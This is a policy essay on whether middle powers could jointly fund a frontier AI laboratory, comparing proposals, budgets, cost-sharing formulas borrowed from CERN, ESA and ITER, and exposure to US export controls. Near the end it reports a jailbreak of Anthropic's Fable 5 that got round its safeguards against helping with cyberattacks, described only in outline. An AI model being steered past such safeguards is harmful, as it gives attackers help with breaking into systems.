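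Washington is more willing to share access. In October the United States and 16 other countries, including Britain, Germany, Japan and South Korea, endorsed the Kyoto Vision, a declaration on science policy. They promised researchers wider access to computing and to "super intelligence" tools, the administration's term for advanced AI, according to IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026). Wider access could help scientists in allied countries, but the declaration does not commit any country to building a model jointly.

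Allied governments may not accept American leadership on Washington's terms either. In November, Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported European opposition to Trump's plans for the alliance. Of the four designs, Open Global Investment would require the least agreement between governments, because foreigners can already buy shares in Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia.

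## Proposals for a joint frontier AI project without the United States

Middle powers could also try to build their own frontier laboratory, though the plans differ enormously in cost. *CERN for AI*, a proposal from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, has a budget of €35 billion over three years. Leicht thinks a serious attempt would take about $500 billion over four years. European governments have agreed to set up a joint laboratory, with initial funding of just over €1 billion.

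### Four meanings of "CERN for AI"

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus first publicly suggested a "CERN for AI" at a 2017 summit in Geneva, according to GCSP, a Geneva security-policy center. He wanted a global collaboration on AI for the common good, according to TelecomTV's *Reality check*, and he admired CERN for tackling problems that industry might neglect.

Other people have since used the name "CERN for AI" for very different projects. The Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, counted 14 prominent proposals and 3 existing projects under that name. They covered a public counterweight to commercial laboratories, a safety institute that tests models, a way to secure compute for Europe, and a joint project to build frontier models. These numbers come second-hand from a comment under *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. The essayist wrote the comment with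 the help of an AI model.

The meaning of "CERN for AI" also varies across other sources. Chatham House, a London think tank, discusses the term in connection with a global institution for safer AI. The EU has used the comparison for InvestAI, its public investment program. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) describes a single facility where all frontier training would take place. A government that endorses a "CERN for AI" could therefore be promising anything from a few hundred safety researchers to millions of chips.

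### The Centre for Future Generations' European laboratory

Under the Brussels plan, a laboratory would build advanced models and study how to make them reliable. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) sets out the laboratory's structure and puts its cost at €30–35 billion, including about €25 billion for data centers. At Leicht's price per installed chip, €25 billion would buy roughly 300,000 chips, a tenth of what he thinks a frontier project needs.

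The research side borrows from ARPA, the American defense agency that funded the forerunner of the internet. Program directors would pick ambitious projects and pay outside teams to work on them, while in-house teams handled sensitive work. Petropoulos and colleagues would accept a success rate of about one program in ten, because a few breakthroughs could justify the rest. At least a quarter of staff and compute spending would go to basic research, such as studying how models reach their answers.

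A board with one political representative per member country would appoint the executive director, set strategy and approve major releases. Each country's voting power would depend partly on how much it paid, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. The director would run daily operations. Two boards of independent experts would advise the politicians, one on whether the laboratory was keeping to its mission and the other on scaling up and releasing models. The laboratory would also write down in advance which new AI capabilities should trigger tighter oversight.

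Britain, Switzerland and Canada would be founders alongside the EU countries and their closest neighbors. Full members would vote and get access to the most sensitive models. Partial members would pay less and get cloud products and research that poses no security risks.

For the legal form, Petropoulos and colleagues recommend a joint undertaking like EuroHPC. They point out that EuroHPC was operating ten months after the Commission proposed it, while a treaty organization would take years. That comparison makes a joint undertaking look faster than it is, since EuroHPC's first exascale machine came years later. EuroHPC also struggled to hire and had only 36 staff at the end of 2023. Its rules give Britain and Canada no vote on where machines go, so a laboratory with non-EU founders would need different rules.

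The Brussels plan only partly resembles the original CERN. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words*, a critique of the Commission's own AI plans, attributes CERN's success to a treaty, purely public funding, long-term commitments, a central site, and a governing body with both scientists and politicians. The Brussels plan has a central site for researchers, but it forgoes a treaty to move faster, accepts private money, and puts only politicians on the main board. Its budget covers only three years, and AI chips last about four, so the laboratory would soon need more money.

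Support for the plan has weakened among the people who made it. In a comment on Silicon Continent, a newsletter about Europe's economy, one co-author says they have "definitely moved away" from a publicly funded effort to compete directly at the frontier. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness* still recommends a CERN for AI, but lists it under long-term positioning rather than immediate actions.

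### The Oxford blueprint

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes a broader partnership in a November 2025 blueprint with 29 authors, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. The blueprint is addressed to "AI bridge powers", countries with strong researchers and some compute but too little money to stay at the frontier alone. It does not list the partnership's members.

These countries would pool compute, researchers and data. They would split the cost of paying experts to label and correct examples, which is the expensive part of producing data. The blueprint reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That number overstates how many are available, because it includes people who left for American companies long ago and would have to be persuaded to return.

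A chart in the blueprint shows that the G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of 79,000 H100 chips in known clusters in October 2025. The United States had 1,079,000, nearly 14 times as many.

The blueprint proposes several safeguards to keep the partnership independent. The partnership could rent foreign compute at first but should move to machines that members own, located on their territory. Members would oversee an appointed leadership that is free to act quickly. They would share research results while protecting trade secrets, and countries could join at different levels depending on the security risk. The blueprint acknowledges that the partnership would still depend on American chips.

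The blueprint projects that the cost of the leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of the leading cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. These sums look affordable, but they cover only one run and one cluster, and a frontier developer also pays for many experiments and replaces its clusters as the frontier moves. The blueprint accepts that members could not match American spending in the short term. They would instead bet on new methods and on reliability, which hospitals, banks and governments may value more than raw ability. The blueprint cites DeepSeek and Mistral, a French AI company, as examples of doing more with less money, but both trail the frontier, and it elsewhere rejects following the leaders as a strategy.

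### Leicht's $500 billion, line by line

Leicht assumes the opposite, that only the methods and scale of the American laboratories are known to work. So his budget covers everything such a laboratory has, plus the cost of keeping a coalition of governments together.

| Item | Cost over four years | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| About 3 million chips in secure data centers | $275–300 billion | Planned buildout of one major American laboratory |
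| Political compensation | $80 billion | Judgment, with no calculation |
| Staff | $65 billion | Assumed numbers of people and pay |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion | About half the sector, near current valuations |
| Rented chips and public supercomputers | $25 billion | Judgment, with one current rental price as a guide |
| Power plants and grid improvements | $10 billion | Judgment |
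| Electricity | $3 billion | Judgment |
| Foreign coding agents | $3 billion | Judgment, for the first 18 months |
| Total | $486–511 billion | |

The items add up to about $500 billion. All are guesses to some degree, and Leicht claims only to have the right order of magnitude. The chip estimate has the firmest basis and accounts for well over half of the total. A 20 percent error in it would change the total by $55–60 billion, nearly as much as the whole staff budget.

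His price per chip may be too high. The EU's gigafactory plan implies about €43,000 per chip, roughly half his figure. At that price, 3 million chips would cost about $150 billion and the whole project about $360 billion. The EU's figure is probably too low, so these totals are closer to a lower limit than a forecast.

Leicht's $65 billion staff budget does not match his own figures. He allows $2.5 billion for about seven founders, $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, $40 billion for 3,000 other staff and $10 billion to replace the shares that recruits would give up, which adds up to $62.5 billion. He also says the senior researchers would each earn $5–8 million a year, which comes to $3–4.8 billion over four years, not $10 billion. With that corrected, the staff would cost about $56–57 billion.

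The $3 billion electricity estimate looks low. Running 5 to 6 gigawatts for a year takes about 48 million megawatt-hours, so $3 billion would pay for only one year at around $60 per megawatt-hour. Many European companies pay more than that. Even tripling the estimate would barely affect the total.

The $80 billion is the hardest item to check. It would fund lower electricity bills, payments to regions that host data centers, and support for people who lose out because of the project. Leicht calls it "effectively a package of bribes", and he has no way of knowing how much would be enough.

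Leicht's project would spend about $125 billion a year, over nine times as much as the European plan's roughly $13 billion. This is the same yearly rate as the $500 billion over four years that OpenAI and its partners announced for Stargate in 2025. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, to rent xAI's Colossus cluster, which is more than the European plan would spend on its laboratory in a year.

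### Obstacles from chips to customers

Chips are the first concern because the United States could block their sale. Leicht finds it hard to believe that a government that used export controls against a frontier model, Fable 5, would let a foreign rival buy 3 million chips. He mainly hopes that Nvidia, which wants more customers, will use its influence in Washington to get the sale allowed, with added pressure from a threat to withhold supplies that American chipmakers need.

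Even with permission to buy chips, the project would need data centers to house them. Carnegie estimates that building these would take between 22 months in the United Arab Emirates and 42 months in Germany. Until its own sites opened, the project would depend on rented machines and on public supercomputers taken from academic researchers. At the price Anthropic pays for Colossus, $25 billion would rent a similar cluster for 20 months, so the money could run out before the first large sites were ready.

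The project would have to hire people who have already built frontier models. Leicht wants former employees of American laboratories because they would bring unpublished methods, and he describes this as "somewhat legal industrial espionage". Hiring them for this purpose may not work for much longer, since the laboratories increasingly keep their teams separate. He would also have the project absorb staff from companies such as Mistral and Canada's Cohere, but not let those companies lead it, because top researchers doubt the companies can reach the frontier.

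Coding agents are a newer problem, because the best ones belong to the companies this project would compete with. Leicht expects AI agents to outnumber people in a frontier laboratory by 2027. Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing other frontier models. The project could pay a high price for access and offer to run the agents on its own chips, but until it had good agents of its own, its rivals could slow it down by cutting off that access.

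Leicht thinks the most likely founders are the EU, Canada and Australia. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would join reliably, because they depend more on good relations with Washington. Without them, the project would lack British researchers and Korean memory chips, both of which it badly needs. The United States could also tempt individual members to leave by offering them data centers and exemptions from export controls. To prevent this, Leicht proposes requiring members to commit most of their money and infrastructure at the start, with no right to take it back.

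Finally, the laboratory would need customers. Leicht hopes for a frontier model within about two years of launch, but expects any lead to last around three months. Coalition governments and companies with strict security needs would buy first, and governments might then have to push other businesses to switch from American models. If the joint model were worse, switching would make those businesses less productive. Leicht expects the laboratory to need subsidies at this stage, but his budget doesn't include them. The oldest chips would also soon need replacing.

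He does not expect any of this to happen. The essay can be read as a plan or as showing that the plan is hopeless. For now, he would rather see middle powers negotiate access and attract American investment.

### Is slightly behind good enough?

A cheaper option is to build a "fast follower", a developer that stays some months behind the frontier. Leicht thinks this fails whether or not the United States keeps selling access to its best models. If it stops, a follower can no longer study or copy them, and second place gives little protection against whoever holds the best. If it continues, importing American models is cheaper than building a follower.

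The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative adds that leading companies can use their profits to fund the next model, and that weaker AI would make the whole economy less productive. Relying on other developers' open-weight models is also risky, because licenses can forbid some uses and security agencies may press companies to stop publishing weights as models become more dangerous.

The opposing case, made by the newsletter Silicon Continent, is that nobody knows how the market will develop, so it makes sense to stay "several tiers behind" and keep options open at low cost. One reader expects most customers to choose older, cheaper models, much as they keep old phones. A more skeptical reader replied that Europe already has Mistral, and that a government-funded competitor would be more likely to hurt Mistral than to change the world market. In July 2026, Semafor described Mistral as the only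 European AI company anywhere near the frontier.

Recent measurements suggest that followers remain close to the leaders on most tasks. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) puts the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, is about six months behind. A year earlier, the Oxford blueprint gave a lag of three months for some open models, so the gap has not widened by this measure.

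Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) puts the gap in cybersecurity at about twice Raschka's figure. That matters for Leicht's argument because Washington gave cybersecurity as its reason for restricting Fable 5. The Brussels plan's co-author also distrusts the scores that Chinese developers report, and cites a May 2026 US government test of DeepSeek's V4 Pro as evidence that open models are falling further behind. All of these comparisons leave out unreleased models that the leading laboratories use internally.

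Leicht describes two futures but omits a third, in which allies can usually buy the best models but sometimes lose access without warning. A model three to seven months behind the best would be a good backup for a hospital or tax office during an interruption, though a poor defense against an attacker with the newest model. But a government that only wants a backup can download an open-weight model today and spend its money on the chips to run it. The case for training a trailing model at home rests on the risk that Chinese and American companies stop publishing weights, and a country would need to start well before that happened.

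### What governments have started

The European Commission announced the EU's Frontier AI Initiative in October 2025 and launched it in Berlin the next month, according to the Commission's *Calling experts! European Expert Forum on Frontier AI*. *Frontier AI Initiative* (2026), in the OECD's policy database, describes the initiative's purpose as coordinating research, infrastructure and governance. So far the initiative has consisted of an expert forum, research funding, a competition, and the existing supercomputer and gigafactory programs.

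The Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition that opened in February 2026, will support one team. The target is a model with more than 400 billion weights, according to Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches "Frontier AI grand challenge"* (2026), and the stated ambition is to outperform the best systems in the world. Size alone will not achieve that, since Meta released a model with 405 billion weights in July 2024.

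*Next Frontier AI*, from Germany's innovation agency SPRIND, describes a €125 million contest that supports ten teams for two years from July 2026. The contest aims to produce at least three European frontier laboratories. An equal split would give each team €12.5 million, which might pay for promising experiments but not for a frontier training run. SPRIND plans to help the winners raise much larger sums afterwards.

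The closest thing to a joint laboratory is the European Future AI Lab. European countries have agreed to set it up with private partners and expect it to start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. Its initial funding of just over €1 billion is roughly what Anthropic pays for Colossus in a month. If the laboratory spent all of it on chips, at the price Leicht uses, it could buy about 12,000, half as many as JUPITER has.

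The timing is also difficult. An EU envoy said Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026), published on November 30. The new laboratory should open about five months into that period, and the EU's target date for the gigafactories, mid-2028, falls just after it ends. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has also called for "pacing" frontier models, according to Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). If that led the top companies to slow down, it would be easier for Europe to catch up.

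### An inspection agency instead

Some people who worry about AI safety think a joint laboratory is the wrong goal. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that the version governments might fund would be another laboratory trying to catch up, which would do little for safety. A version that combined a pause with a merger of the leading companies could help, it argues, but is politically unrealistic. The essay instead calls for a treaty banning the most dangerous kinds of AI, followed by an agency to check compliance, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all called for some form of international oversight.

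This argument depends on the essay's stated premise that weak enforcement harms safety more than a lack of research does. The Brussels plan assumes nearly the opposite, since it treats reliable AI as an unsolved scientific problem. Both could be partly right, because inspectors need tests that can detect a dangerous model, and a laboratory could help develop them. The Future of Life Institute's 2024 description combines the two institutions, with an agency that supervises the shared laboratory and lets countries accumulate large amounts of compute only if they accept its rules.

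An inspection agency, however, would do little to reduce dependence on American firms. It might stop a company from training a dangerous model, but it would not give Canada or Germany a model to use when Washington cuts them off. It would also need the United States to admit inspectors, and the State Department rejected a global framework for governing AI in June 2026. The two ideas compete mainly for the attention of the same few ministers, who would have to persuade Washington to accept inspections or to keep selling them chips. They compete less for money, because the IAEA's regular budget is under €500 million a year, a tiny fraction of what either laboratory would cost.

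## How the cost of a joint project could be divided

Governments that share an AI project can divide its cost by national income, as CERN does, or let each member choose which parts to fund, as the European Space Agency (ESA) does. They can also negotiate fixed shares, as the members of the fusion project ITER did, or charge by use, as the satellite operator Intelsat did. National income is probably the best basis for a joint laboratory, because it puts a similar burden on every member and is hard to manipulate. Governments often want contracts for their own companies in return for their money, but an AI project would have fewer contracts to offer because so much of its budget would go to Nvidia.

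To compare the methods, suppose the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada, South Korea and Australia together spend $100 billion a year. That is less than the $125 billion a year Leicht's laboratory would need.

### By national income

CERN's 25 member states pay CHF 1.23 billion between them in 2026, according to CERN's *2026 annual contributions*. Germany pays 20.4 percent, Britain 15.1 percent and Estonia less than 0.2 percent. The basic formula is simple:

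*Member's payment = total budget × member's national income ÷ all members' national income*

States that divide costs by the size of their economies need to choose which data to use. CERN's *Scale of contributions for 2011* (2010) used three years of net national income, which is what a country's residents earn after an allowance for worn-out buildings and equipment. CERN converted the figures into Swiss francs at recent exchange rates. Its council revised the method in December 2025, but each member's percentage for 2026 still broadly follows the size of its economy.

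The table uses rounded 2025 gross domestic product (GDP) in place of net national income. CERN similarly used GDP in 2011 to estimate the income of Bulgaria and Romania, which it put at 72.3 percent of GDP. Applying one ratio to all six members would not change their shares.

| Member | GDP | Payment with six members | After Japan leaves | After Canada gets credit as host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | $21.0 trillion | $59.5bn | $67.7bn | $67.7bn |
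| Japan | $4.3 trillion | $12.2bn | None | None |
| United Kingdom | $4.0 trillion | $11.3bn | $12.9bn | $12.9bn |
| Canada | $2.3 trillion | $6.5bn | $7.4bn | $3.4bn in cash, $4.0bn in kind |
| South Korea | $1.9 trillion | $5.4bn | $6.1bn | $6.1bn |
| Australia | $1.8 trillion | $5.1bn | $5.8bn | $5.8bn |

With six members, each pays about 0.28 percent of its GDP. If Japan leaves, each remaining member's bill rises by 14 percent, and the EU covers about two-thirds of the gap. A government considering this formula should ask what it would owe if the next-largest member left.

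The last column shows the case where Canada hosts the site and provides land and power worth $4 billion a year. About $3 billion of this is electricity for 5 to 6 gigawatts at $60 per megawatt-hour, and the rest is land and grid connections. Canada still contributes $7.4 billion, but less than half of it in cash. The other members pay the same as before, because the project would otherwise have to buy the land and power.

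They might not accept Canada's valuation, though, and could value the electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour because Canadian hydropower is cheap to produce. Canada would then owe another $1 billion a year in cash. They could also argue that the host should pay extra, since it gets most of the construction work and permanent jobs.

Exchange rates also affect how much each member pays. If the yen fell by 10 percent, Japan's bill would drop from $12.2 billion to $11.1 billion, and the other five would make up the difference. The members would have to decide whether to recalculate every year or fix the rates for several years.

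An income formula also gives a government no reason to pay more than its share, even if its companies would benefit. However, CERN's *Member States' Industrial Returns and Statuses* classes a country as "poorly balanced" if its share of supply contracts is smaller than its share of budget contributions.

### A core budget plus optional programs

The European Space Agency (ESA) divides its core budget among members by income and lets them choose whether to contribute to most of the rest. The core, which includes the science program, is about 20 percent of the total, according to The Space Review. The ESA Convention bases contributions to the core on average national income over three years and caps each country's share at 25 percent.

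That cap would not work if the EU joined an AI project as a single member. The EU would pay 25 percent instead of 59.5, and Australia's share would almost double, from 5.1 to 9.4 percent. If the 27 EU countries joined separately, the cap would not affect any of them, because even Germany has only about 14 percent of the group's GDP.

The costs of optional programs are divided by the same income scale by default, but the participants can agree on different shares. Under the annexes to the Convention, a member that wants to stay out must formally declare this within three months (FCDO, 1981). Unless the participants agree otherwise, each must pay at least a quarter of its normal percentage.

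Suppose the AI project had a $20 billion core for safety research and shared services, and an optional $80 billion program to train frontier models. If South Korea and Australia joined only the core, they would pay about $1 billion each. The EU's total would rise to $65.1 billion, almost as much as it would pay if Japan left a project with no optional programs.

In practice, governments choose very different amounts. In November 2025 they promised ESA's exploration program €2.98 billion, 21 percent less than the €3.77 billion requested, according to ESA's *Subscription to optional programmes at the CM25* (2025). But they offered €92.6 million for a €60 million program to help companies develop Earth-observation products. Luxembourg paid €11.4 million toward a digital model of the Earth, four times as much as Germany. Letting governments choose what they pay raises money that an income formula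 would miss, though not always for the programs that need it most.

Governments contribute partly because they expect their companies to get the money back in contracts. This is called geographic return, and ESA measures it with a ratio:

*Return coefficient = member's share of contracts ÷ member's share of contributions*

Contracts for more advanced technology count for more. The ideal coefficient is 1. The Convention originally set a minimum of 0.8, which ESA's council can raise. If a country falls below the minimum, the director general has a year to propose and carry out a remedy within the usual contract rules. If the imbalance persists, correcting it takes priority over those rules. All members get a coefficient between 0.9 and 0.95 over five years, according to European Spaceflight's *ESA Director General Reaffirms Geo-Return Policy as “Fundamental”*.

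The drawback of geographic return is that ESA may have to choose a supplier for its nationality and split work among more companies than a project needs. European Spaceflight links growing criticism of the policy to delays in the Ariane 6 rocket. In his 2024 report on European competitiveness, Mario Draghi blamed geographic return for Europe's slow response to new rocket technology, according to European Spaceflight's *EU Report Advocates for Scrapping ESA Geo-Return Policy*. But Draghi also blamed slow decisions and the lack of a preference for European launchers, so it is hard to say how much of the damage came from geographic return.

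ESA has considered letting governments adjust their contributions to a launcher development competition after the contracts are awarded, according to European Spaceflight's *Discussions Underway to Relax Geo-Return for European Launcher Challenge*. Companies would be free to choose their own teams. This would remove much of the pressure to spread work among contributing countries, but it would also leave the budget uncertain until late in the process, which would be awkward for a laboratory that has to order chips in advance.

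Optional funding can also let countries benefit from something that others pay for. France's state auditors complained that the Ariane program depended mainly on France, Germany and Italy, and wanted ESA to make the program compulsory, according to Agence Europe's *French Court of Auditors wants European partners to participate more* (2019). Members that paid to train a frontier model could make the same complaint if members that had not paid expected to use it.

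### Fixed shares paid in kind

ITER is building an experimental fusion reactor in southern France. Its seven members negotiated their shares of the construction cost, with Europe paying 45.46 percent and China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States paying 9.09 percent each. France, as host, pays a fifth of Europe's share, which is as much as the United States pays, on top of its payments into the EU budget. The *Budget 2026* (2026) of Fusion for Energy, the EU agency that manages Europe's contribution, includes €170 million from the host state. France also provides the land for free. It therefore pays extra for hosting ITER, whereas Canada received a credit in the example above.

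Under ITER's five-to-one ratio, the EU would pay $50 billion of the AI project's cost and the other five members would pay $10 billion each. Australia would pay almost twice as much as under the income formula. Equal shares are easy to negotiate among countries of similar size, but Japan's economy is more than twice as big as Australia's.

ITER's members planned to deliver about nine-tenths of their contributions in kind, according to ITER Organization's *ITER Members*. Each component has an agreed value in a special unit, which was worth $1,000 in January 1989 and €2,082 in 2024. A member earns that credit in stages, as ITER accepts each milestone in the work, whatever the component actually costs to make:

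*Member's cash bill = its agreed share of the total − its credits for deliveries*

This protects the other members if a magnet costs twice as much as its maker expected. It also lets governments spend most of the money at home, which makes a contribution easier to defend to voters. But the agreed values can become unrealistic. When a member hands a task back to the central organization, it has to pay the difference between the task's agreed value and its estimated cost. ITER Organization's *2024 Financial Report* (2025) records €9 million of these payments in 2024.

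The same accounts show how cash makes up for missing deliveries. By the end of 2024 the United States had earned 6.1 percent of all in-kind credits, well below its 9.09 percent share of the cost. ITER asked it for €61.6 million in cash that year, but asked Japan, which has the same share, for only €24.2 million. Members had paid €5.35 billion in cash by then (ITER Organization (2025)), more than 60 percent of all recorded contributions. The accounts understate in-kind work because they exclude work toward milestones that ITER has not yet accepted and any spending above the agreed values. Even so, ITER has needed far more cash than "nine-tenths in kind" suggests.

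Late payment has been a smaller problem for ITER. At the end of 2024 Russia owed €22.7 million, more than half of its cash bill for the year. It had sent the money in December, but the transfer failed for what ITER calls compliance reasons. An AI project that depended on regular payments would need reserves even if every member were willing to pay.

The delays have been much worse. ITER was supposed to produce its first plasma, the hot gas in which fusion takes place, in 2018. In 2016 its council moved the date to 2025, and in June 2024 its managers announced another plan, as Nuclear Engineering International reports. Research is now due to start in 2034. The 2001 plan put Europe's share of the construction cost at about €2.7 billion, at 2008 prices. The EU later estimated it at €6.6 billion, about two and a half times as much, according to the ITER Organization. The European Court of Auditors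 has since found that changes to the project's scope and schedule increased its legal, technical and financial risks, according to Science|Business' *Changes in the scope and milestones for ITER*.

Part of ITER's trouble comes from dividing the work among its members. Europe is making five of the nine sections of the vacuum vessel and South Korea made the other four, so two sets of manufacturers had to learn the same difficult job. The sections have to fit together precisely, and repairs to them and to a heat shield stopped assembly of the vessel for nearly two years. A single supplier could also have made mistakes on a machine that nobody had built before, so the division of work can't explain the whole delay.

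### By use

Under the simplest version of this method, each member pays for its share of the computing time:

*Member's payment = total cost × member's chip-hours ÷ all chip-hours used*

Intelsat's members paid for the circuits they used and invested according to quotas. If an AI project also charged members for use, heavy users would pay more, and a country with few AI researchers would not have to subsidize those users. The next table adds this method to the three earlier ones, using an invented pattern of use.

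| Member | By income | Core plus options | ITER's ratio | By use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | $59.5bn | $65.1bn | $50bn | $50bn |
| Japan | $12.2bn | $13.3bn | $10bn | $15bn |
| United Kingdom | $11.3bn | $12.4bn | $10bn | $15bn |
| Canada | $6.5bn | $7.1bn | $10bn | $8bn |
| South Korea | $5.4bn | $1.1bn | $10bn | $7bn |
| Australia | $5.1bn | $1.0bn | $10bn | $5bn |

Charging members by use is risky because an idle cluster costs almost as much as a busy one, since electricity would be only about 3 percent of the budget. If Japan stopped using its 15 percent of the hours and nobody took them over, the price for the others would rise by 18 percent, which could persuade more of them to leave. Charging by use also makes little sense for a joint training run, because every member would want the finished model and none could say which part of the run it had used.

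Member states could pay for buildings and chips according to national income, then pay a small fee for each chip-hour they use to discourage waste. A member could sell any hours it didn't need to another member.

### Why AI is different

ITER expects its experimental equipment to last 20 to 30 years and its IT equipment only four. If a project writes off its chips evenly over four years, a chip loses half its value in two years, while a fusion magnet loses at most a tenth. A fixed credit like ITER's would overpay a member that delivered chips late. The credit should fall with time, so that $10 billion of chips delivered a year late would count as $7.5 billion.

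Falling chip values would also reward countries for waiting to join. ESA charges new members an entry payment related to the current value of its assets. If an AI project had bought $75 billion of chips, a country joining two years later under the same rule would make a payment related to a value of $37.5 billion. It would also benefit from the models and methods that the founders had paid to develop. A fair entry payment would have to include those, and they are much harder to value than chips.

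The biggest obstacle is geographic return. By the Carnegie estimate, computing equipment makes up about three-quarters of a data center's capital cost, so if the six members spent their whole $100 billion on data centers, only about $25 billion would be left for their own companies. ESA's return coefficient measures only how fairly members share the contracts placed with their own firms, so Japan could have a perfect coefficient of 1 and still get just $3 billion of contracts for its $12.2 billion.

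This is a little too pessimistic for a full laboratory. Computing equipment would take 40 to 50 percent of Leicht's budget. Some of the money for chips would also return to members indirectly, since Nvidia buys memory from South Korea. But most of the remaining contracts would be for construction and power, which a host is best placed to supply. Splitting the site among several countries to spread this work would add costs and make large training runs harder.

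CERN gives its discoveries away, and the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006) requires ITER's members to license new inventions to one another for free for publicly funded fusion research. An AI project could instead sell what it produces, give members shares in proportion to what they paid, and divide any profits accordingly. Early losses could make those shares worthless, so a finance ministry should not count on them to repay its contribution.

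### Choosing a formula

A joint laboratory needs a large, predictable budget and produces something that all its members want, so an income formula suits it best. Governments could add optional programs for specialized work, such as medical models, while keeping contributions to the main training budget mandatory. In-kind contributions make sense for land, power and staff, as long as the members agree on prices before choosing a site. The laboratory should buy the chips itself, with cash, so that they arrive when needed and work together as one system.

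Other forms of pooling need simpler rules. For a jointly purchased supercomputer, EuroHPC's rule that members match the EU's money ties each funder's computing time to its payment. Countries that link their national machines can keep paying for their own and settle any imbalance in chip-hours. Investors in an American data center could negotiate fixed shares and receive matching amounts of computing time. In a hosting deal, the host only needs to price its land, power and permits and ask for computing time of equal value.

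### Making it costly to leave

ITER has the strictest withdrawal rules. No member could leave for the first ten years, and the host can never leave. A member that withdraws still owes its share of the construction cost. If the AI project adopted these rules and Japan left, the other members' shares of the construction costs would not rise as long as Japan kept paying.

A treaty can't guarantee that its members will pay their share. In December 2007, two months after the ITER agreement took effect, the US Congress cut nearly all American funding for the project for that budget year. The agreement leaves disputes to consultation and mediation, and arbitration requires the consent of those involved.

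ESA is more flexible. A country can leave an optional program if costs rise more than 20 percent above the agreed budget, but it still has to pay its share of spending already approved. The participants can also agree unanimously at the start that anyone who leaves will owe its entire share of the original budget. Japan's share of a four-year, $400 billion AI project would be $48.7 billion. If it left halfway through, it would still owe $24.4 billion.

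Deposits would make such a debt easier to collect. Suppose each member paid one extra year's contribution in advance and got it back at the end only if it stayed, and a member that left also lost its shares in the laboratory. If Japan left after two years, it would avoid $24.4 billion in further payments but lose its $12.2 billion deposit and its 12.2 percent stake. Ignoring interest, Japan would expect to save money by leaving only if it thought the laboratory would be worth less than $100 billion at the end. Without the deposit, that threshold would be $200 billion. The thresholds are the same for every member because each member's payments, deposit and stake depend on the same percentage.

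The threat of losing shares therefore deters members strongly while the laboratory is doing well, but only weakly when it is failing, which is when they are most likely to want to leave. Deposits work in both cases, but the six governments would have to find another $100 billion before the project started. The deposits would also be too small to keep a host country from leaving. Canada's would be $6.5 billion, while the chips on its territory could be worth more than ten times that.

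American pressure could also lead a member to leave despite losing its deposit. A ten-point increase in US tariffs could cost Japanese exporters and their American customers more in a year than the $12.2 billion Japan would forfeit. The deposit would still cover Japan's payments for a year while the remaining members looked for a replacement or cut the budget.

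## Who can cut off access to shared compute

The US government can stop new American chips from reaching almost any data center in the world. American cloud and AI companies can close an account or withdraw a model within hours, and a host government can cut the power even faster. Chip suppliers and lenders can also take a site out of use, but they usually need weeks or months. Members of a joint project might accept penalties for leaving, but those penalties would not bind any of these outsiders.

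### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, the US government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

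Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic disabled both models for every customer that night. Blocking only foreigners would have meant checking the nationality of hundreds of millions of users. Anthropic's older models stayed available, so customers could switch to those, to a competitor's model, or to a model with downloadable weights.

The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that keep Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. The company said the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It replied that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in playing down the danger, but it also pointed out that the US government and Britain's AI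 Security Institute had helped test the safeguards before the launch.

The order lasted 18 days. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after reviewing the security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

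Companies had little reason to expect the order. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes it as the first known use of export controls of this kind. The Commerce Department had long held that a foreigner who used software on an American server without downloading it was not receiving an export, a position the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A company that wants to fight such an order has few options because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from ordinary court review.

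The shutdown hurt American customers as much as foreign ones, which probably made it harder for the government to sustain. Foreign GPS users were once protected in a similar way because they shared a signal with Americans. AI companies may now build nationality checks so that they can obey the next order without cutting off Americans. Those checks would make it easier for the government to keep a ban on foreigners in place.

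### Why a data center on allied soil would not have helped

The June order applied to people, so the location of the chips made no difference. Suppose Anthropic had been running Fable 5 for Norwegian hospitals on chips at Narvik. The doctors would still have been foreign nationals and Anthropic an American company. It could have closed their accounts from California or disabled the copy of the model in Norway. The hospitals would have lost access to Fable 5 even if the Norwegian government had kept the chips powered.

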